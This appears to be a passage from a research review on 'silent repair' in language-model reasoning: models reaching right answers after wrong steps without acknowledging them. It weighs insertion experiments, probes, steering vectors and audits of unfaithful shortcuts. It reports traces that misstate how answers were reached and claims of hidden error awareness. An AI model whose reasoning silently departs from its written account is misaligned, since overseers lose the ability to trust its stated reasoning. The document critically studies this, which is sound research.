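Jia and Mu use "silent bypass" to mean reaching the right answer without commenting on the inserted error. On GSM8K, Gemma recovered from 96% of the inserted errors, nearly always by silent bypass. In the formal argument, outcome-only training encourages a slip if the model recovers from it more often than its average accuracy on the same problem. Gemma's recovery rate is above its overall accuracy of 86.5%, but Jia and Mu inserted errors only into problems that Gemma had solved, where its average accuracy was probably higher too, so their figures don't show that the condition holds.

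Recovery from one wrong step shows that the answer didn't depend on that step. The model may still have needed the correct steps before it or the new ones it wrote afterwards. They interpret the results as a shift from decorative traces on easy tasks to traces the model needs on hard ones, but the results don't justify calling the easy traces decorative.

The comparison of datasets also mixes difficulty with the kind of error, since only GSM8K had numerical errors. To separate the two, Jia and Mu added textual errors on GSM8K and numerical ones on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic. Gemma's propagation rates were:

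| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Textual error | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Propagation was higher on the harder task with either kind of error. Jia and Mu's regression on 28,584 continuations attributed 98.8% of the explained deviance (a measure of fit similar to explained variance) to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. This overstates the role of difficulty, because the regression's top difficulty level contains only multistep arithmetic with numerical errors, so part of the effect attributed to difficulty may come from the kind of error. In the table above, the kind of error makes a difference of 46 points on that task.

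Results within MMLU are more convincing, because the format and the kinds of error stay the same across subjects. Gemma's propagation rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where it answered 93% of questions correctly, to 53.7% in global facts. On every dataset, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and propagated more errors. This fits the view that propagation depends on how hard a task is for the particular model. Llama's propagation rate for numerical errors rose from about 12% on GSM8K to about 78% on multistep arithmetic.

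When Jia and Mu inserted textual errors into GSM8K traces, 97.7% of Llama's continuations were empty. Llama apparently treated the inserted claim about the answer as the final answer and stopped. Jia and Mu left this result out of their main comparison, but it shows that inserting an error can trigger behaviour unrelated to how a model handles mistakes in its reasoning.

The size of a numerical error made little difference to Gemma. Within a task, the propagation rate varied by at most about 4 points whether the error added 1 to a number, doubled it, or doubled it and added 3. Yee and colleagues did find an effect, possibly because they added 101, a far more conspicuous change to the small numbers in a school problem.

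Studies disagree on whether early or late errors do more harm. In Jia and Mu's tests, Gemma propagated 33.5% of early errors and 22.5% of late ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found that late errors did more harm to Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. An arithmetic error at step 2 of 4 lowered accuracy by 14.64%, and one at the last step lowered it by 51.69%. The results probably differ because Jia and Mu's latest errors came three-quarters of the way through the trace, which left room for repair, whereas an error in the final step is often in the answer itself.

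### Counting silent recoveries

The silent and acknowledged columns in the table of models are much less reliable than the propagation column. A keyword rule and then Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, sorted Gemma's recoveries. Haiku was told to count a recovery as a self-correction even if Gemma only used the right value without flagging the error.

Jia and Mu had all 15,336 of Gemma's recoveries sorted again under four versions of the instructions. The share labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The propagation rate could not change, because they re-sorted only the continuations that had not counted as propagation.

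Human readers were more consistent. Two annotators independently labelled the same 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4%. They judged 86 of the 119 supposed self-corrections in the sample to be silent. Of the four versions of the instructions, the one that gave 89.2% matched their judgement best, with 84% agreement. Applying that version to all of Gemma's continuations would classify about 64% as silent and 8% as acknowledged, compared with 45% and 27% under the published labels. On GSM8K, the annotators agreed with 98.6% of the published labels, so the high silent share there is fairly reliable.

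Some of these silent recoveries aren't silent repair in the strict sense, because following the inserted sentence would not necessarily have led to a wrong answer. In the typical disputed case, that sentence named an option that did not exist, or even the right option, and Gemma continued without comment. Yee and colleagues had checked by hand whether following each error would lead to a wrong answer, whereas Jia and Mu's filters applied to the original solution.

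The annotators also found that the BIG-Bench Hard propagation rate is probably too high. In 14 of 35 sampled cases counted as propagation, the answer was right, and the program that extracts answers had usually picked up a stray letter A instead. In a small random sample, correcting such mistakes lowered propagation on these tasks from 11 to 6 cases in 25. That is still above the 4 in 27 on MMLU and 0 in 8 on GSM8K, so the datasets stay in the same order.

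### Predicting and steering the response

Jia and Mu also tested whether Gemma's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, indicate how it will respond to an error. They recorded the activations just before, at and just after the inserted error, and used them to train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a model's behaviour from its activations.

The best probe for predicting error propagation was right 86.2% of the time. The best probe for predicting all three outcomes was right 75.3% of the time, only 8.1 points better than always guessing the most common outcome. The same kind of probe had scored 99.9% with labels from the keyword rule alone, because those labels depended heavily on the kind of error the researchers had inserted and the probe had learned to recognise the kind of error. A probe may still gain some accuracy by recognising easy tasks, since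 the outcomes differ so much between datasets.

The probe for silent recovery agreed with human labels from an earlier pilot study 66.7% of the time. Always guessing "silent" would have agreed 60.6% of the time. The probe beat that guess by 21 points on MMLU, tied it on GSM8K, and did worse on BIG-Bench Hard.

Jia and Mu tested whether these signals control the behaviour by using activation steering, which meant adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activations while it wrote. In the main test, none of 726 steered continuations from cases of silent recovery ended in a wrong answer. Cases of propagation stayed wrong about 94% of the time, and steering along random directions had equally little effect. Steering along eight directions at once corrected 14 of 57 cases of propagation at the strongest setting. There were too few acknowledged corrections to draw a conclusion about them. The probes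 therefore help somewhat in predicting the response to an error but give almost no ability to change it.

### Expressed doubt

The DeepSeek distill was the only reasoning model in Jia and Mu's study. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) studies only reasoning models. It uses 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that nine open models had all solved. The researchers altered each model's own trace at one of five points and sampled eight continuations each time. Some alterations were wrong steps, false mathematical facts or irrelevant text. Others were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model or a paraphrase of the trace so far.

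Under most alterations, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly all problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest kept more than 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

A classifier then searched the 20 sentences after each alteration for expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces express doubt. The share jumped immediately after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that ended in the right answer. Paraphrasing instead removed many of the hedges, and doubt stayed at about 8% in the text that followed. Accuracy also fell more consistently than after any other alteration. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery.

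This evidence doesn't establish that doubt causes recovery. Paraphrasing also changed the style of the trace and usually made the rest of it much shorter, and either change could lower accuracy. A more direct test added the word "Wait" after the alteration in the logic problems. When the alteration was the start of an unrelated train of thought, this raised the share of problems with mostly right answers by up to 20.5 percentage points. When it was a wrong step or a false fact, the gain was about one point or less. The models already recovered from most of these errors, so there was little room for improvement, but the test doesn't show that they need to express doubt to recover.

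Expressions of doubt also include cases where the model has no error to correct. When the inserted step was correct but came from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. Von Recum and colleagues show that reasoning models often comment after a disturbance, but they did not count how many recoveries left the error unmentioned.

Recovery also takes extra text, which a length penalty would discourage. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote traces 9% to 32% longer than the originals, and the ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote almost five times as much.

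### Inserted errors are not the model's own

Jia and Mu concede that no model would spontaneously write some of the sentences they inserted. They defend the method as a way to simulate wrong text entering a trace from outside, such as from a faulty tool or a retrieved document. That use is reasonable, but silent repair caused by training involves errors the model makes itself.

As a check, Yee and colleagues looked at natural errors in 74 usable faulty solutions by GPT-4. In 7, a calculation error of the kind they had inserted carried through, and in 6 the model tried to skip steps. They call this preliminary evidence that their errors occur naturally, but more than 80% of the faulty solutions went wrong in other ways.

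Recovery rates in insertion experiments are probably higher than the rates at which models recover from their own errors. Researchers insert errors into traces for problems the model has just solved, but its own errors are more likely on problems it finds hard. Models may also acknowledge inserted errors more often than their own, because the inserted text may not match their style, and models sometimes express doubt about unfamiliar text even when it is correct.

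One experiment suggests that who wrote a trace matters less for whether a model recovers from the error. Von Recum and colleagues had models continue each other's altered traces. Whichever model had written the trace, QwQ-32B, one of the strongest, recovered in at least 97% of cases, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in 65% to 68%. The experiment leaves open whether who wrote the trace affects how often a model mentions the error.

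### Distilled models and the role of reinforcement learning

The DeepSeek distill propagated errors at a lower rate than Gemma or Llama on two of the three sets. On GSM8K, Gemma's rate was slightly lower than the distill's. Jia and Mu describe the distill as an RL-trained model and suggest that reinforcement learning gave it a habit of checking its work, but the comparison doesn't support that explanation.

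The researchers inserted the errors into the numbered steps the model writes after its thinking block, not into the block itself. Keeping the thinking block in the prompt would have made recovery much easier, because the block would usually have contained the right answer already. They also kept only solutions with at least four steps after the block. Their set-up solved 38.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with about 85% in public tests of the model, so the solutions they studied were an unusual sample of its work.

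More fundamentally, the distill learned by imitation. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own report, DeepSeek produced its smaller models by fine-tuning existing ones on reasoning data generated by the large R1 model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports about 800,000 samples for the Qwen-based versions, and Vector Institute's *deepseek r1* page states that this stage involved no reinforcement learning. Whether the distill comments on errors or repairs them silently, it may be copying R1. Five of the nine models that von Recum and colleagues tested are distills of the same family.

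R1's habits also cannot be attributed to an outcome-only reward. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 before its reinforcement learning on thousands of example traces, some of which came from prompting models for answers with reflection and verification. Later stages added more fine-tuning, a reward for keeping the trace in one language, and, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, a safety reward that scored the reasoning as well as the final response.

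Comparing one model before and after training would avoid these problems. Jia and Mu tried this for instruction tuning with the base version of Gemma, but it rarely wrote enough separate steps for the method to work. For reinforcement learning, a better candidate is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model with rewards only for the right answer and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's use of "wait" increased suddenly during training. This is a sign of more visible checking, but a word count doesn't show how many errors the model corrected openly or how many it repaired without comment. None of these insertion experiments included R1-Zero.

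## What the model's internal activations show during silent repair

When a model repairs an error without comment, a reader can't tell from the text whether the model detected the error or never relied on the wrong step. Several groups have investigated this by applying probes and steering to the model's activations, as Jia and Mu did. A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about that property, though the model may not use that information. A steering vector is often the average difference between the activations in two kinds of run. Adding it to the activations tests whether that direction can influence the model's behaviour.

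Studies usually report a probe's success as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Right answers after wrong thinking

The Janet's eggs example comes from an experiment on four open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and three distills of DeepSeek-R1 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Phan and colleagues inserted the same kind of slip into the thinking for every problem in GSM8K and in MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. A small model then checked both the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer against the correct answer.

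The R1 distills gave a right answer after wrong thinking in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases and 41% to 59% of MATH500 cases. Their thinking recovered in fewer than 6% of GSM8K cases. By contrast, Qwen3-4B's thinking recovered in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases. It gave a right answer after wrong thinking in 20.1% of GSM8K cases and either 10.8% or 5.8% of MATH500 cases (the paper's text and table disagree).

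Phan and colleagues describe recovery within the thinking as explicit correction. But their checker only tested whether the conclusion was right, so thinking that went from 6 eggs used to 9 eggs left without acknowledging the error would also count. The figures for Qwen3-4B are therefore upper limits on how often the model explicitly corrected an error.

### Whether the answer redoes the problem

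The answer about Janet's eggs works through the whole problem again, but the same model also does this when nobody has altered its thinking. In the unaltered run that Phan and colleagues print beside the altered one, the thinking reaches 18 dollars, and the answer then recalculates 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The model could therefore get the right answer without detecting the error, just by habitually writing out a full solution after thinking.

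They ran several variants to test other explanations. The table gives the share of GSM8K cases with wrong thinking and a right answer.

| Variant | Qwen3-4B | R1 8B | R1 14B | R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Newly written problems | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
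| Thinking stops right after the slip | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |

GPT-5 created the new problems by changing the names, numbers and setting, so Janet's eggs became Carlos's oranges. The models can't have memorised the answers to these problems, but they still reached them after incorrect reasoning.

Hiding the question doesn't prevent the model from recalculating the answer. The trace about Janet still states that she collects 16 eggs, eats 3, uses 4 and charges 2 dollars, which is all the model needs. Hiding the question does show that the model reads the trace, because it has no other source for these numbers. The forced opening doesn't prevent recalculation either. In the printed example, the model writes the required phrase and then solves the problem again from the beginning. But the phrase did lower the repair rate, which fell from 53.8% to 32.2% for the 32-billion-parameter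 model on MATH500.

The most informative variant stops the thinking right after the slip. The answer then has to contain nearly the whole solution, yet the models were correct at least as often as in the original set-up. This is expected if the models normally redo the problem when writing the answer. The controls rule out memorised answers and a complete disregard for the trace, but recalculation alone could still explain the results.

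A stricter test prevents the model from calculating in its answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on six models, including the three R1 distills, in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They changed the conclusion at the end of the thinking, then either let the model answer normally or made it answer immediately. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the changed conclusion came without an argument, the 32-billion-parameter distill adopted it in 17% of normal answers and 40% of immediate ones. With a plausible argument attached, the figures were 43% and 63%. Immediate answers followed the changed conclusion more often than normal ones in 11 of 12 comparisons on GPQA, but in only 6 of 12 on factual recall questions, which require little calculation.

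This supports the view that the model reasons further while writing its answer. That reasoning doesn't fully explain why the answer disagrees with the changed conclusion, since the model often rejected that conclusion even when it had to answer at once. The model could have used the original reasoning, which was still in the thinking before the changed ending.

The same study offers some evidence on outcome-only training by comparing the 32-billion-parameter distill with Skywork-OR1, which is that distill after further RLVR. Averaged over the conditions, Skywork-OR1 followed the changed conclusion 30% of the time on GPQA and 50% on factual questions, compared with 41% and 82% for the distill. Xiong and colleagues infer that RLVR strengthens hidden computation at the answer stage, but a model that had merely become better at the questions would also reject more false conclusions, and the comparison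 covers only one pair of models.

### Repair without an inserted error

Phan and colleagues also ran the four models on the original problems, without inserted errors. Correct answers after incorrect reasoning were rare, but the exact rate depends on the denominator used.

| Model | GSM8K, all samples | GSM8K, samples with wrong thinking | MATH500, all samples | MATH500, samples with wrong thinking |
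|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2% | about 5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| R1 8B | 1.9% | about 11% | 0.0% | 0% |
| R1 14B | 0.5% | about 7% | 0.4% | about 9% |
| R1 32B | 0.5% | about 9% | 0.2% | about 8% |

On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter distill's thinking was wrong in only 17.5% of samples, and 1.9% of all samples combined wrong thinking with a right answer. The MATH500 percentages are based on one or two problems.

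Even the 11% is far below the 55% for inserted errors. Phan and colleagues conclude that models rarely use their critique ability on natural traces. Recalculation would also explain the gap, because a model makes most of its own errors on problems it finds hard, where a second attempt may well repeat the mistake.

These figures cover only errors that remain at the end of the thinking. If the model repairs an error partway through, the thinking counts as correct, so the overall rate of silent repair could be much higher. Measuring that rate requires checking the individual steps.

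### What the probes detect

Phan and colleagues looked for an internal sign of repair by training a probe to distinguish clean runs from repaired ones, in which an inserted error had led the thinking to a wrong conclusion but the answer was right. They used 1,000 GSM8K training problems and averaged the activations over the words of the answer. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.996 for every model on both problem sets.

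This probe may only detect that a corrupted trace came before the answer, because the activations at each word depend on the text before it. To test this, the researchers applied it to runs in which the inserted error had led to a wrong answer. The probe classified 64% to 68% of these failed runs as repaired, compared with at least 98% of the repaired ones. The researchers considered 64% to 68% close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and concluded that the probe detects recovery. But a probe that responded only to repair would have classified nearly all the failed runs as clean, so the result suggests that this one responds to both the corrupted trace and the outcome.

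A second probe distinguished repaired runs from failed runs with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99 on GSM8K and between 0.86 and 0.96 on MATH500. All of these runs contained an inserted error, so the corrupted trace can't fully explain the result. However, these activations also came from the answer. By that point the model is already writing 3 + 4 = 7 or repeating the 20 dollars, and the probe may be detecting which one.

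Activations from before the answer give a different result. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong results in the earlier turns of multi-step arithmetic problems and probed the activations on that context. The probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five set-ups, including Qwen3-4B with thinking switched on. The same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the model would go on to give a wrong answer, so the error was detectable whether or not the model recovered. The tasks differ from those of Phan and colleagues, but this result is a reason to suspect that their second probe depends on the words of the answer.

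### The critique vector

From the same clean and repaired runs, Phan and colleagues calculated what they call the critique vector, the average difference in activations at a given layer:

$$v = \text{mean}\left(h_{\text{repaired}} - h_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

During steering, they added the vector v, multiplied by α, to each activation at that layer. An α of 1 strengthens whatever distinguishes the repaired runs, and an α of −1 weakens it. The words the vector most promotes include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" in Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" in the 32-billion-parameter distill.

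On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50%. Adding it also improved all four models at finding errors in written solutions, by about 2 to 3 percentage points on the ProcessBench benchmark and 1 to 7 on BIG-Bench Mistake. For comparison, steering with the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

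The vector influences how models handle errors, but it may do so by making them write out checks of their work. In one problem, Bailey receives 5 dollars a week for 8 weeks, and the inserted opening gives the total as 30 dollars. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter distill checked only that 70 + 30 = 100 and kept its wrong answer. With the vector added, it wrote "Wait", noted that 5 × 8 is 40, and corrected the result. This correction is acknowledged, even though the vector came from runs with silent repairs. The accuracy figures don't separate acknowledged corrections from silent ones.

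Adding the vector produced only small gains on ordinary benchmarks. Across four models and four benchmarks, it raised accuracy in seven cases, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two, though Phan and colleagues report consistent improvement. The largest gain, for Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME competition, was two more correct answers out of 30. Qwen3-4B also gained about 5 points on GSM8K, but its accuracy there without the vector was 57.7%, compared with 96% in the table of unedited runs, and the researchers don't explain the difference. They suggest that a vector derived from arithmetic slips helps little when a model lacks the knowledge to solve a problem, and that adding it at every step can lead the model to revise correct work.

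### Hidden error awareness

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models carry an internal error signal that can't be used to correct the error. They label a trace as wrong if its final answer is wrong, so none of the wrong traces are silent repairs. But the study does address whether activations can reveal an error that the text doesn't acknowledge.

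In one trace, Qwen2.5-3B had to calculate how much milk 52 cows produce in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It got 260 litres a day but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7, and it rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. The probe gave the trace an error score of 0.93 out of 1.

From the first step alone, the probe predicted whether a trace would end right or wrong with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier given only the text of that step. The model's confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of wrong traces, confidence was at least 4 and the error score was above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as concealment.

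The text classifier is a weak comparison, because it works from word frequencies and can't check a calculation. A capable reader might find more in the same text. The probe's score of 0.787 also has a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84, so the size of the gap between the probe and the classifier is uncertain.

Problem difficulty is another possible explanation, because a probe that detects hard problems can predict failure before the model has made any error. To control for difficulty, the researchers sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces on the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both kinds. Wrong traces had clearly higher error scores in three of four models, but barely higher scores in Qwen2.5-14B (0.50 against 0.45). The only reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter R1 distill, showed no significant difference, and the trend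 was in the opposite direction.

### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in four ways:

- **Steering.** They removed part of the probe's error direction from the activations while the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger, and the strongest setting cost the smaller model 6.
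- **Selection.** They generated up to 12 traces and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 traces, the smaller model reached 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote among the answers. A perfect selector would have reached 88%.
- **Revision.** Asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the answer was actually wrong raised it by 1 point.
- **Patching.** They mixed activations from a right trace into a wrong one on the same problem. An equal mixture lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

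Selection, revision and patching failed for different reasons. Selection requires the probe to rank several traces on one problem, and a probe that mainly tracks difficulty can't do that. Revision failed even with perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong, so the obstacle was the model's inability to correct its work. In patching, the activations from the other trace didn't fit the surrounding text and the output became incoherent, so the experiment couldn't establish whether the error signal matters.

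The paper's title calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal", which is stronger than these results warrant. In the patching experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, a gain that Yuan and colleagues don't discuss. The percentages fit a sample of about 15 problems, so the gain may be only two problems. This is weak evidence of a causal effect, but it doesn't support the claim that there is none.

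### Why the steering results differ

The two steering experiments made nearly opposite changes. Phan and colleagues added a vector associated with having just passed an error, which made the model more inclined to check its work. Yuan and colleagues subtracted a direction associated with being wrong, hoping to leave correct reasoning. If an internal error signal prompts a model to check its work, subtracting that signal could make repair less likely. The studies derived their directions from different contrasts, so the null result in one doesn't refute the gain in the other.

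The kind of error also matters. Phan and colleagues' models faced arithmetic slips that someone else had inserted into problems the models could often solve, so an extra check was frequently enough. Yuan and colleagues studied the model's own failures on MATH500, where a model may check a step and still not know how to fix it. Both studies found small and uneven gains on ordinary problems.

Other studies also found error signals that were easier to detect than to use. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic game in which a program can determine whether each position can still lead to the target. By the end of a trace, their probes predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. They built steering vectors in three ways, including one that directly optimised for right answers,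 but none consistently improved the model's reasoning. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a modest error signal on medical questions, but steering with a fixed vector did not correct the errors.

A probe can still help by identifying which steps to redo. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) used a probe to flag suspicious additions in the traces of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and asked the model to redo them. This corrected up to 11.8% of 178 wrong steps, and most versions of the request left all 22 wrongly flagged steps intact. Because the correction came from a second attempt at the sum, the result shows that an outside program can use the probe's signal, but not that the model uses it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests that such requests often fail because the model's stored activations from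 the wrong step still influence what it writes next.

### What "the model knew" can mean

A trained classifier can detect from these models' activations that a step is wrong. The activations may also encode the right value. On three-digit additions, half of which Gemma had got wrong, Sun and colleagues trained a probe that could read the first digit of the correct sum from Gemma's activations with over 90% accuracy. The probe succeeded only in the later layers, although the numbers to be added were already readable in an early one, which suggests that the probe wasn't doing the addition itself. The researchers therefore think that the model holds partial, noisy information about the right result. A model that writes 3 + 4 = 6 could also have a 7 encoded in its activations and available for a later step.

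It doesn't follow that the model gave the right answer because it noticed the error. To show this, researchers would have to find a signal at the end of the thinking that predicts repair, then remove it and see the model answer 20 dollars instead of 18, while clean runs stay correct. The closest existing test is subtracting the critique vector. This lowered Qwen3-4B's score by more than 20 points on GSM8K problems with inserted errors, but lowered none of the four models' scores by more than 1.4 points on unedited MATH500 problems. But the researchers steered the whole run, so the subtraction may have worked by suppressing explicit checks in the thinking.

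The results also do not show that a model is hiding what it knows. To hide an error, the model must be able to report it and not do so, and a confidence rating is a poor test of this. When Goel and colleagues asked models for confidence ratings, the models nearly always gave one of two values, and the error rates for the two were indistinguishable. A high rating for a wrong trace may therefore mean only that the ratings carry little information.

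## How often silent repair appears in unedited traces

Finding silent repair in unedited traces requires checking each step. Phan and colleagues compared only the end of the thinking with the answer, so their figure of at most 1.9% of unedited samples leaves out errors repaired earlier in the thinking.

### A search through ordinary answers

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent repair in five models that answer without a separate thinking phase. Each model answered about 23,000 problems once, in numbered steps. The problems came from GSM8K, from MATH (12,500 advanced high-school problems) and from the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU.

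A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reviewed the responses in four passes. It discarded those with wrong answers, marked each step in the rest as correct or incorrect, and classified the incorrect steps as unused, openly carried forward, or silently corrected later. In the last pass, it re-examined each apparent silent correction on its own. The table gives the share of correct answers that were still flagged after that pass.

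| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.00% | 0.44% | 0.22% |
| GPT-4o | 0.08% | 1.14% | 0.70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.01% | 1.85% | 1.12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04% | 1.97% | 0.94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12% | 2.07% | 2.14% |

That makes 825 flagged answers, of which 738 are on MATH and only 19 on GSM8K.

The banana problem is their main example. Raj cuts some bananas from a tree, leaving 100. He has eaten 70 of the ones he cut and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o wrote the faulty equation y = 2 × y, which implies that the basket is empty and that the tree started with 170 bananas. It then replaced the equation without comment and reached the right answer, 310, so the trace fits the definition of silent repair. But GPT-4o had stated the relation correctly in words just before the equation, so the error may have been a slip of notation, with little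 to repair.

In a second, clearer example, Bernadette wants to reach a premiere 5 minutes before Wayne. Her drive takes 16 minutes and his takes 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that she must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives, which is only 5 minutes before he leaves. In the next step it replaced the 9 with 21 without comment, then subtracted Wayne's 4 minutes to get the right answer, 17.

The other three printed examples are doubtful. In the dragon problem, the error was harmless, and in the negative banana price problem, two errors may have cancelled out. In the third, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a muddled reason for adding one plant to a garden and reached the accepted answer of 9. The judge flagged this trace on the grounds that the total should have been 10 or 11, although the first pass had counted 9 as correct. The examples aren't a random sample, and one comes from DeepSeek V3 on GSM8K, where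 that model's final count is zero. They can't be used to estimate the judge's error rate, but they show that its flags need checking.

### False alarms and rare events

When silent repairs are rare, even a good judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of right answers contain a silent repair, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 2% of the other right answers. Out of 10,000 right answers, it flags 100 real cases and 198 false ones. The reported rate is about 3%, three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flags are wrong. If the judge catches only 80% of the real cases, about 71% of its flags are wrong.

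With π for the true rate, t for the share of real cases the judge catches and f for its false-alarm rate, the share of answers it flags is

$$\text{flagged} = t\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

which gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged} - f}{t - f}$$

If the judge flags 2% of answers and catches 80% of real cases, the true rate is about 1.9% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 1.3% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and zero with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The MATH figures therefore mean little without an estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate that is accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

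Judges are rarely that accurate in a single pass. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested several judges on solutions that human experts had already checked. The most accurate, OpenAI's o1-mini, wrongly reported errors in 2.1% of the error-free solutions for GSM8K, 4.9% for MATH and 8.3% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

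On GSM8K, Arcuschin and colleagues' judge flagged at most 0.12% of any model's answers after repeated passes, so it can't have falsely flagged more than that. The false-alarm rate could be higher on MATH, because judges raise more false alarms on harder problems. Later passes can also only remove flags, so each one adds to the number of real repairs missed. The true rate of silent repair on MATH could be close to zero or above 2%.

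### Memorised answers

In an earlier version of their paper, Arcuschin and colleagues presented the banana trace as some evidence that restoration errors arise naturally in current models. In the 2026 version, they moved it to an appendix on negative results and concluded that they had found no evidence of such errors beyond likely contamination. Contamination is likely because all three problem sets include questions published before the models' training data ended.

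Silent repairs could come from memory. When a model works on a familiar problem, it can calculate the next value from the steps so far or recall it from a solution it has seen. If it has made a slip, recalling the right value returns the trace to the correct solution, but the text doesn't explain the change because the value didn't come from the written steps. A repair of this kind would be weak evidence of how the model handles errors on new problems.

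There is little evidence that this happened in the flagged cases. Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models that recalled old Putnam problems, weren't among the five in the audit, and the audit's data didn't include those problems. Arcuschin and colleagues also suspect that writing out related work makes a memorised answer easier to recall, but say they have no evidence for this.

The model doesn't seem to have needed memorisation to reach the 21 minutes in Bernadette's problem, because they are the sum of her 16-minute drive and the 5-minute gap, both already in the trace. Phan and colleagues' models repaired inserted errors on newly written problems too, so those repairs didn't require memorisation either. The direct test would be to repeat the search on problems written after the models were trained. Arcuschin and colleagues did this for illogical shortcuts, a different flaw, but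 not for restoration errors.

### Illogical shortcuts on the Putnam

The shortcut audit used 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess, and compared three reasoning ("thinking") models with three non-thinking counterparts. A judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether the step contains an obviously invalid deduction, whether the answer relies on it, and whether it is retracted later. One of the researchers then reviewed every response the judge had flagged.

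In one case, Qwen 72B had to find the integer a for which one polynomial divides another. It wrongly claimed that two complex numbers were roots of unity, then wrote that "after testing and verifying" it had found a = 2. That answer is correct, but the trace contains no test. This flawed-but-correct trace is not a silent repair, because the model never replaces the bad step with a good one. The judge is asked to look for steps that the answer still depends on, which would exclude most silent repairs.

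| Thinking / non-thinking model | After manual review | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on / off | 4.4% / 18.8% | 22.8% / 34.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 / DeepSeek V3 | 1.2% / 3.7% | 9.9% / 27.8% |
| QwQ 32B Preview / Qwen 72B | 2.4% / 8.7% | 16.5% / 43.1% |

The thinking model has the lower rate in every pair, with either judge. The reviewed Qwen figures seem to have swapped denominators. They match one case in 41 for QwQ and ten in 115 for Qwen 72B, but QwQ solved 115 problems and Qwen 72B solved 41. Correcting this would widen the gap, with rates of about 1% for QwQ and 24% for Qwen 72B.

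The thinking models had fewer shortcuts, which is the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning training taught models to reach right answers through bad steps. The difference in problems solved doesn't explain the gap. R1 solved 172 problems and V3 solved 81, so R1's right answers probably include harder problems, where one would expect more flaws.

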